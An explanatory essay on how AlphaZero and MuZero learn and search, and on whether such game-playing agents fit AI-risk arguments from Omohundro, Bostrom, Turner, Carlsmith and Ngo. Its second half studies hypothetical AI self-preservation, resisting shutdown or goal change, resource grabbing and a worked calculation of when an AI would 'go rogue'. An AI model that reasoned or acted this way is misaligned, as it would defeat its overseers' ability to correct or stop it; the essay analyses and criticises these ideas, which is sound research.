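# Game-playing reinforcement-learning agents as consistent optimizers without self-models

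## How AlphaZero and MuZero learn and choose moves

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing millions of games against itself. MuZero, which followed about two years later, learned the same three games and 57 Atari video games. Neither program has a model of itself, but both are much like the single-minded optimizers in arguments about the dangers of AI. One such argument, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, uses a chess-playing robot as its example.

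Strong players have also noticed AlphaZero's single-mindedness. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of the program's games and found in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". He added that traditional engines can drift in positions that offer nothing concrete to calculate. An impression of style is weak evidence of how a program works, but AlphaZero's workings are simple enough to follow step by step.

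### Reinforcement learning in a board game

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and sooner or later receives a reward, which is a number. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the only reward comes at the end of the game. The agent's objective is the quantity its choices serve to raise. AlphaZero's objective is the expected result of the current game, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

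An episode is one complete game. When it ends, the score is final and the next game starts afresh. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. A value is an estimate of the expected final result from a position. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position from which the agent would win 60% of its games, draw 20% and lose 20% has a true value of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The agent receives its only reward at the end of the game, but a good value estimate lets it judge a position mid-game without playing it out.

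In self-play the agent plays both sides, so it always faces an opponent of its own strength and gets experience from both viewpoints in each game. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, learned from human experts' moves as well as from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random play and beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

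AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm to three games with almost no changes between them. AlphaZero broke sharply with earlier chess engines because it used none of the chess-specific tools that Stockfish, a 2016 world computer chess champion, relied on at the time. Stockfish judged positions by human-designed features, such as piece values, king safety and pawn structure, and combined them with a very fast search full of chess-specific shortcuts, a book of opening moves and a table of solved endgames.

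### A network with two outputs

At the centre of AlphaZero is a deep neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. In symbols,

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position and θ stands for all the weights together. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and it is the network's policy: a first guess, before any looking ahead, at which moves deserve attention. The output v is a single number, the network's estimate of the value of the position.

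For chess, the network receives a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Of these, 112 show where both sides' pieces stand in the current position and the seven before it, and whether those positions have repeated. The other seven give the colour of the player to move, the number of moves so far, each side's castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which matters because fifty such moves make a draw. No grid holds the clock, the opponent's identity, the results of earlier games or any fact about the computer doing the calculating.

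The output p covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving). The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to one. Before training, the weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

### Looking ahead

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of moves and averages the values of the positions they reach. The root of the tree is the current position, and each legal move is a branch to a new position with branches of its own. During training, each search ran 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

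In each simulation, the program starts at the root and picks moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position to the tree, and the network computes p and v for it. For each move on the path, the program then adds one to the number of simulations that have taken it and includes v in their average value. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the exact result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The program uses the same rule to pick moves for both sides, with values read from the viewpoint of the side to move, so the search in effect assumes an opponent who judges positions as AlphaZero does.

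In slightly simplified form, the rule for picking a move inside the tree is to take the one with the highest score, where

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the simulations that have taken the move so far. P is the move's prior, the probability the network gave it when it first evaluated the position. N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, and n is the number that took this move. The second term is an exploration bonus, and the constant c sets its weight relative to Q. The bonus is large when a move has a high prior but few simulations have taken it, and it shrinks as n grows.

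*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, gives the rule in full. In this version, c is nearly constant, rising from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations. MuZero also rescales Q to between 0 and 1 before adding the two terms, which changes the balance between value and exploration but not the logic of the rule.

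For example, suppose a position has two legal moves, c is 1.5, and 16 simulations have run, so √N is 4. Move A has a prior of 0.7, 12 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 4 visits and an average value of 0.25.

- Move A scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 4 / 13, or about 0.42.
- Move B scores 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 4 / 5, which is 0.61.

The next simulation therefore tries B. If the search stopped now, however, AlphaZero would play A, even though it estimates a higher value for B. In a match it plays the move with the most visits, and A leads by 12 to 4. This rule is sensible because an average over four simulations is weak evidence, and the next few could easily lower it. But it means the move AlphaZero plays can differ from the move it currently rates highest, which matters for judging how consistent its play is.

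Searching longer usually removes the conflict. If the two averages stayed at 0.10 and 0.25, the rule would keep favouring B until the moves had equal visits, about 30 each, after about 60 simulations. After 800 simulations, B would have roughly 626 visits and A 174. In a real search the averages change as the tree deepens, and a move that looked good early can look worse later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues' December 2018 journal paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, traces one such search from a game against Stockfish, at intervals from a hundred simulations to a million. The program explored pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed one to d5.

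Averaging also makes the search fairly tolerant of mistakes in the network. A traditional engine uses minimax, which assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single evaluation up to the root. If one evaluation far down the tree is badly wrong, it may be the one that reaches the root. Silver and colleagues argue in the 2017 preprint that the network's errors tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree. They offer this as a likely reason why the method works with a neural network, but they did not test it separately.

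### How finished games change the network

During training, AlphaZero picks each move at random in proportion to its visits, rather than always playing the most visited one. In the example above, after 16 simulations, it would play A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The program also adds some random noise to the priors at the root. Both keep self-play varied, since a program that always played the same opening would learn little about others.

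When a game ends, the rules give its result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the result z, and the search's visit counts at that position, written as a list of proportions π. The weights change so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. Suppose the training data contains four similar positions, three that led to wins (scored 1) and one that led to a loss (scored −1). If the network gives all four the same prediction v, the squared error is smallest when v is 0.5, their average result. The network can therefore learn graded estimates from results that are only wins, draws or losses.

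The middle term measures how badly the network's move probabilities p match the search's proportions π, and it is smallest when they are equal. In the two-move example, the network began with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. After 16 simulations, the visit proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the term is about 0.57, barely above its minimum, so training on this search changes the network little. After the imagined 800 simulations, the proportions are near 0.22 and 0.78. The term is now about 1.02, compared with 0.52 for a perfect match, and training pushes the network strongly towards B.

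The last term penalizes large weights, which discourages the network from fitting chance features of particular games. Its c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule. Gradient descent, a standard procedure, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

A better network improves the search, which produces stronger games and better training targets, and these improve the network again. The journal version reports 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions in all. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of Google's specialised chips. The preprint reports 44 million self-play games for chess.

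AlphaZero's loss rewards the network for predicting game results accurately and matching the search's move choices, but does not directly reward winning. The search favours winning because its selection rule prefers moves with a high Q, and training then copies the search's choices into the policy. AlphaZero therefore pursues its objective explicitly in the search and in compressed form in the network's initial move probabilities.

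### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search depends on an exact simulator of the game. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the search uses the rules to work out the position that follows a move, to determine which moves are legal, and to recognise the end of the game. Few settings outside board games come with such a simulator. MuZero instead learns a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to predict what follows from its actions.

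MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations (board positions or screen frames) into a hidden state, a block of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that each node of the tree holds a hidden state instead of a position.

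To train, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, computes the hidden state at the start, and feeds in the next five actions from the recording. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the proportions from the search, the predicted value with the result, and (in the Atari games) the predicted reward with the points scored. It then adjusts all three functions together.

MuZero trains its hidden state only to support predictions of policy, value and reward. No term in the loss requires the hidden state to resemble the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it, so two positions can share a hidden state if their differences never affect these predictions.

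MuZero works "without the rules" only in the sense that it has no built-in copy of them. The game itself still enforces them. It supplies the list of legal moves at the root of MuZero's search tree, though deeper in the tree MuZero relies only on what it has learned about which moves occur. The game also carries out each move MuZero plays and returns the result. For chess, the designers lengthened the input from 8 past positions to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly.

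In Atari games, points arrive throughout play, and MuZero's value function estimates the sum of future points, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step. A point about 230 steps away therefore counts half as much as one scored now. Because these games can run very long, the training target for value adds up the discounted points from the next ten steps and uses the search's own estimate for everything after them. In the board games there is no discount, and only the final result counts, as with AlphaZero.

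### What people write and what the network learns

The table sets out the division of labour in the board games.

| Part of the program | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a win, draw or loss | People write them | People write them |
| Rules of the actual game | People write them | People write them |
| What follows from a move, inside the search | People write the rules | The network learns it |
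| Legal moves inside the search | People write the rules | The network learns them, except at the root |
| End of the game inside the search | People write the rules | The network learns it |
| Search procedure and its constants | People write them | People write them |
| Form of the network and the training loss | People write them | People write them |
| Policy and value | The network learns them | The network learns them |

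DeepMind's team also made smaller decisions for AlphaZero. The team stopped chess and shogi games that went on too long and counted them as draws. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, a threshold the team had chosen.

People write the whole objective. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, accordingly classifies AlphaZero as "goal-directed", a class for systems that optimize an explicit reward, and keeps a separate class for systems that define their own objectives. The label is only a classification, but it fits the algorithm. Learning affects how well AlphaZero predicts and pursues z, but does not change how the program computes z from the final position.

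The network's weights stay fixed during play. Training updates them using recorded games, and later games use the new weights. From one move to the next, the position changes and the search builds up new statistics, but the network that evaluates positions is the same at move 60 as at move 1. DeepMind used fully trained networks in the matches, so AlphaZero started each match game with the same weights, even after a loss. Any apparent adaptation to an opponent within a game comes from a fresh search from a new position.

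### What the programs achieved

Silver and colleagues published the first AlphaZero results in December 2017. In 100 chess games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 of 100 shogi games against Elmo, that year's computer shogi champion, and lost 8. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

The journal paper a year later used longer games, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues also started matches from the most popular human openings to check that AlphaZero had not just mastered a few favourite lines, and it won the match against Stockfish from each opening.

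AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The two programs ran on different hardware, each on the kind that suited it, and Stockfish could not use the chips AlphaZero depends on. The match is therefore a better comparison of the two complete systems than of their search methods alone.

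*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. It is general only in a limited sense, because DeepMind used the same algorithm and network architecture for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game.

In results from November 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, with a somewhat smaller network at each node. Schrittwieser and colleagues also let both programs search for up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. In Go, MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero at every search time tested, so searching with its learned model worked about as well as searching with the exact rules.

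MuZero's median score across the 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The best earlier program, R2D2, had reached 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. But in the main test MuZero scored below the human testers in six games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0 and the human score was 4,753.

Search also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped rising at around 100 simulations per move, which the MuZero team suggest may be due to errors in the learned model. MuZero played the Atari games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves directly from the policy. By the end of training, the policy had learned much of what the search had found. An agent of this kind can therefore act as a capable optimizer while barely looking ahead when it chooses a move.

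Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that volunteers based on AlphaZero, remains in use in 2026. Its latest stable release was in November 2025. DeepMind's AlphaProof extends AlphaZero's approach from games to mathematical proof.

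## What AI risk arguments require of an agent

AlphaZero pursues the result of one game and then starts on the next. The best-known argument that a chess-playing machine could be dangerous predates it by almost ten years. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that unless its designers are very careful, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He derives these aims from the robot's goal of playing chess, without assuming that its designers put them there. He calls them drives, meaning tendencies that appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless explicitly counteracted.

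### From playing chess to self-protection

Omohundro went through the steps in a ten-minute talk at the conference, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). In outline, they are:

1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Its internal design does not matter, because neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all face the same pressures.
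2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm improves everything it does from then on, so it has reason to improve itself. A botched change could corrupt its goals just as permanently, so it also has reason to study itself and spell out its goals first.
3. The system will come to weigh its goals as a rational economic agent would, by maximizing the expected value of a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), since other ways of choosing leave it open to exploitation.
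4. It will protect that utility function, because a future version with different goals would stop serving the present ones.
5. It will protect itself. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly.
6. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

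The robot goes from wanting to win to protecting itself at the fifth step of the argument. This step does not require a survival instinct, nor does it require the robot to have already improved itself or made its preferences consistent. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces it to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays none, then the robot should try to stay on. The arguments for the other drives have the same form, but each relies on a different prediction.

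| Drive | What the robot must be able to predict |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | If someone turns it off, it will play no chess |
| Keeping its goal | With a different goal, it will play less chess |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms will make it play better |
| Copying itself | Its copies will play more chess |
| Acquiring resources | More resources will help it play better |

The first four predictions are about the robot's own operation, goals or design. To make them, the robot needs a self-model, a representation of itself as a thing with properties, which it uses to choose actions. The prediction about resources can be mostly about the outside world.

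The fifth step depends heavily on what the robot values and can foresee. Suppose its goal is to win as many games as possible, and its operators plan to turn it off tonight. If it plays on until then, it will win 10 more games. If it instead spends the evening trying to disable its off switch, it has an even chance of staying on and winning another 1,000, which gives it 500 expected wins.

If the robot instead cares only about the current game, which will finish before the operators arrive, it gains nothing by disabling the switch. If it still wants as many wins as possible but predicts only moves and positions, none of the futures it compares includes the switch, so it never calculates whether disabling the switch would bring more wins. A robot that can make this calculation but has no actions except chess moves may still be unable to act on the result.

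Omohundro states part of this requirement in the talk, where he says a system will foresee its own later modifications if it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He is less explicit about how far ahead the goal must extend, but his examples all assume an open-ended future. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a summary on his website, describes someone trying to add checkers to the robot's utility function. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess. This reason applies only if the robot's goal includes how much chess it plays in future, beyond the result of the current game.

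He also allows some exceptions to goal protection, though he considers them rare. An agent might accept a new goal if refusing would probably lead to its shutdown, and a very poor one might take payment to promote a marketer's products. Another might adopt a desire for retribution and make it known to deter attackers.

The wording of the goal also matters because a chess robot will have some internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number directly and stop playing. Omohundro compares this to rats that press a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refuse food. He thinks designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. The robot that defends itself in order to play more chess therefore already has a goal that refers to the world outside its own memory.

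### The objection from real chess programs

Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without trying to copy themselves or stay switched on. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, argues that more computing power would not make them try. According to the essay, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, which consists of positions and moves. More computing power lets the program search that space more thoroughly, but cannot lead it to a plan outside the space, because its goal does not apply to anything there.

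The usual reply is that Omohundro is describing a different kind of machine, a robot that can reason about its own operation and change its own code. He expects the drives only in systems powerful enough to do so. Both sides can therefore agree about a program that searches only chess moves, but they disagree about what such programs could become. In his talk, Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference, would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement. The Utrecht essay denies that a chess program could reach that architecture through computing power alone, though it then raises the harder case of algorithms with a wider search space.

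In 2016 Omohundro recalled other objections from critics, who told him that he was anthropomorphizing, or that the drives would arise only in evolved systems or only in systems built on logic. He answered that the same reasoning applies to anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria. This broad claim fits poorly with the requirement that the agent foresee the effects of its actions. A bacterium moves away from poison because its ancestors survived by doing so, and it need not predict anything. Selection can produce self-protective behaviour without a self-model, but the chess robot did not evolve, and Omohundro's argument about it relies on the robot's ability to reason.

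### From drives to theorems

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve other goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The standard examples are self-preservation, resource acquisition, technological development and self-improvement.

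These arguments were informal until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of them in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They use a comparison from chess to answer the worry that nobody can predict a superintelligent machine. A weak player cannot foresee a strong program's next move but can be confident about who will win. Similarly, they argue, we might predict that a very capable agent will gather resources even if we don't know how.

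Their model divides the universe into n regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are open to it. Its utility is a sum over the regions,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent chooses whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

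The proofs use the fact that extra resources never reduce the agent's choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that never reduces the agent's resources and at some point adds to them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If the agent can also reach a better outcome with those resources than without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.

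Their toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two regions of three bits and the agent starts with no energy. The agent does not care about the first region, which reads 1, 1, 0. The second reads 0, 0, 0, and each 1 there is worth one point. Using only the second region, the agent can burn one bit to flip another, scoring 1. If it burns all three bits of the first region, it can flip all three in the second and score 3.

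A third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the first region. In this example, every best plan would still take resources from the region as long as the region's best and worst states differed in value by less than 2 points. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that humans live there. They argue that an agent indifferent to these humans will not simply leave them alone, and will trade with them only if it cannot gain more by taking what it wants.

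Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe the model's limits. It assumes an agent that can find the best possible plan, which no real system can do in a complicated environment, so it does not show when a limited agent would begin to behave this way. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. A rule that certain states deprive the agent of all useful actions could stand in for death, but they call such fixes somewhat ad hoc. The theorems therefore derive resource-seeking for an agent outside its world, but not the self-preservation for which the chess robot is famous.

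### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks results of this kind show much less than their authors claim. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems, and one of its two main targets is the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger claim that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

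Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot, which Omohundro likens to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, has no such competing values, so Thorstad's point applies less directly to an agent with a single goal. An argument about such an agent still has to show that the goal requires that much power.

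Thorstad's 2026 paper focuses on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and prove that, in a precise sense, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down for good or go to one of three other states and stay there. Across all the ways of assigning four different values to these four states, shutdown has the highest value in only a quarter, so the agent avoids it in the other three quarters.

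Thorstad first objects that this is the wrong conclusion. A reason to avoid shutdown would help explain why humans could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not explain why the agent would try. An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense only puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad notes that the goal might be to save the whales.

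He also argues that designers could easily remove the supposed threat by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent counts sheep there and can never leave. With nine such states in the simplified case, one of them ranks best in nine out of twelve orderings, so by the same reasoning the agent would now usually go to Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour in the original case.

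Thorstad's remaining objection is that such a count doesn't tell us what any particular agent will want. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't luck that he helps, even though he could rob, blackmail or murder her. To predict what an agent will want, we need to know how it learned its values. The objection is especially strong for a chess program, because people write its objective by hand and nobody has to guess which of many possible goals it ended up with.

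Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful for many purposes. Tarsney (2025) develops a formal framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he thinks the claim may predict little, partly because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

### Carlsmith's conditions

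Later writers have tried to say exactly which kinds of agent the argument covers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined a six-premise argument that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, put the probability at about 5% and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He deliberately avoided relying on utility maximization. The systems that concern him have three properties:

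- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are broad and accurate enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people and the real world would bring about.

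Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is less demanding than Omohundro's definition of a rational agent. A planner does not need an explicit utility function, long-term objectives or the ability to modify itself, and it can work in separate episodes with no aims between tasks. Carlsmith counts MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo as agentic planners, but not thermostats or balls rolling downhill. He left open whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, qualifies, because it was unclear how far it acts on anything like a representation of long-term consequences.

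Strategic awareness is a more demanding condition. An agent that meets it plans with a model of the world that can predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if the agent had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith says AlphaGo does not meet this condition, because its models are limited to the Go board. In his view, then, a program can plan in pursuit of an objective and still lack a world model that would make power relevant to its plans.

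In a 2025 essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith gave a longer list of what an AI needs in order to "go rogue", his term for seeking power in harmful ways that its designers did not intend. To meet the agency prerequisites, the AI must first be able to plan, and its behaviour must come from its planning. A language model that writes a business plan on request may be able to plan without having chosen its words for their consequences. The AI must also consider a plan that involves going rogue, which requires a good enough model of the world to recognise such a plan.

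Another prerequisite for agency is "adequate execution coherence", which means that the AI's later behaviour is coherent enough for it to carry out the plan it chooses now. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then stays at home fails this condition. Coherence in expected utility theory is a different property, which concerns whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. An agent could have consistent preferences at every moment and still abandon its plans because those preferences keep changing. It could also reliably carry out a plan while having preferences that no utility function describes.

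The arguments have two requirements for an AI's motivations. The AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. Extra computing power might help with a coding task, but an AI that has to finish in ten minutes may not have time to hack into more machines and benefit from them.

Carlsmith's incentive prerequisites concern whether an AI's best rogue option is better overall, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative. This depends on how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. A rough calculation shows how these factors interact, though Carlsmith does not assume that an AI adds them up exactly. Suppose success is worth 100 points,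 minus 30 for the AI's objections to the necessary steps, failure is worth −80, and carrying on as normal is worth 10. With an even chance of success, going rogue is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = −5, so the AI carries on as normal. With a 99% chance, going rogue is worth about 68, so the AI goes rogue.

Older arguments paid little attention to incentives because they often imagined an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore what would happen if it failed and find a route that avoids whatever it objects to, so even a slight benefit from power may be enough to motivate a takeover. For weaker systems, the usefulness of power does not determine what they will do, and Carlsmith says his 2021 report somewhat neglected this. He thinks AI agents in 2025 already met the conditions on planning, execution coherence and caring about outcomes,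 at least in weak forms. He found it harder to judge whether they consider rogue plans or look far enough ahead.

### Ngo's six traits

Carlsmith described his 2021 report as closest, among earlier analyses, to one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo separates the goals an agent has of its own from its design objective, which is what people designed or selected it to do well at. He suspects that game-playing programs such as AlphaStar can be very good at their design objectives without understanding what those objectives are. An agent has goals of its own, in his account, to the extent that it has six traits:

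- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects over large distances and long periods.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
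- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo imagines an AI that learns from abstract, third-person data and develops a sophisticated world model that leaves out the AI itself. Ngo, like Carlsmith, uses "coherence" to refer to unity in action. Humans often lack it, for example when their impulses conflict with their considered aims.

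Ngo argues that training has to select for these traits, because they do not emerge just from a system becoming more intelligent. Training always takes place on a relatively small scale, so an agent would acquire large-scale goals only by generalizing from what it learned. He still takes the possibility seriously, because humans evolved in small groups and some now try to influence the whole world. Training in complex, competitive environments would also favour agents that plan further ahead than their rivals. The six traits are therefore compatible with both an excellent specialist that never looks beyond its task and an agent that carries its goals from a simulation into the real world.

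### Four conditions

Carlsmith's advanced capability condition affects how much harm an agent could do, and his incentive condition affects whether seeking power would be worth it. His other conditions, together with Omohundro's argument and Ngo's traits, largely reduce to four requirements. An agent needs all four to protect itself in the way Omohundro describes, but it might seek resources without much of a self-model.

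1. **Coherent pursuit of an objective.** The agent chooses actions for their outcomes and keeps to a plan well enough to carry it out. Omohundro also expects its preferences to fit expected utility theory, but Carlsmith does not require this.
2. **A self-model.** When the agent chooses actions, it uses a representation of itself as a thing with properties. To protect itself, it must represent the fact that it can be on or off. To protect its goals, it must represent the fact that they could change.
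3. **The means to affect its own operation or goals.** At least some of the agent's available actions make a difference to whether it keeps running, how it works or what it aims at.
4. **An objective and a world model that reach beyond the episode.** The agent values outcomes that come late enough for survival or power to help bring them about, and its world model covers enough of the world to show how they would help.

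## What coherence means for an agent that values only winning

Omohundro expects a powerful agent to have coherent preferences, meaning that they fit the axioms of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out these axioms in the 1940s. AlphaZero is unusually easy to check against them because its objective distinguishes only wins, draws and losses.

### The four axioms

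The axioms are about preferences between gambles. In chess, a gamble is a set of probabilities of winning, drawing and losing, such as a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. A sure draw is a gamble with one possible result. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the axioms for reinforcement-learning agents, and each has a simple chess version.

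Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two gambles. Suppose a player is offered a draw in a position that she would win 60% of the time and otherwise lose. She can prefer to play on, prefer the draw, or find them equally good. She violates the axiom only if she can't compare the two options, as some people can't compare justice with mercy.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A player who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss must also prefer a win to a loss.

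Independence is less obvious. It requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix each with the same third gamble in the same proportion. If a player prefers a win to a draw, she should also prefer a 30% chance of a win to a 30% chance of a draw, if she loses the rest of the time either way.

A reasonable-sounding instruction can break the independence axiom. Suppose a team captain tells a player to go for a win but never to accept more than a 10% risk of losing. She turns down a gamble with an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, and takes a sure draw instead. Now suppose a coin toss gives her a draw on heads and her chosen option on tails. Choosing the gamble now gives her a 40% chance of winning, a 50% chance of a draw and a 10% chance of losing. This is within the limit, so she prefers it to the sure draw, even though the coin changed both options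 in the same way. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with a hard limit on a second quantity can break independence, and they give another example that breaks continuity.

If a player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, continuity requires a break-even point, which is a chance of winning, with a loss otherwise, that is exactly as good to her as a sure draw. A player who prefers a certain win to a draw, but would take the draw over any gamble that risks a loss, even one with a 99.9% chance of winning, has no such point.

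Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. We can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing any preference. Chess tournaments score a win, draw and loss as 1, ½ and 0. If we double these scores and subtract 1, we get AlphaZero's 1, 0 and −1, so the two scales express the same preferences.

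### The cost of going in circles

The theorem does not explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that it should is the money pump. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She would pay a small sum to swap her apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple, leaving her with an apple again and less money.

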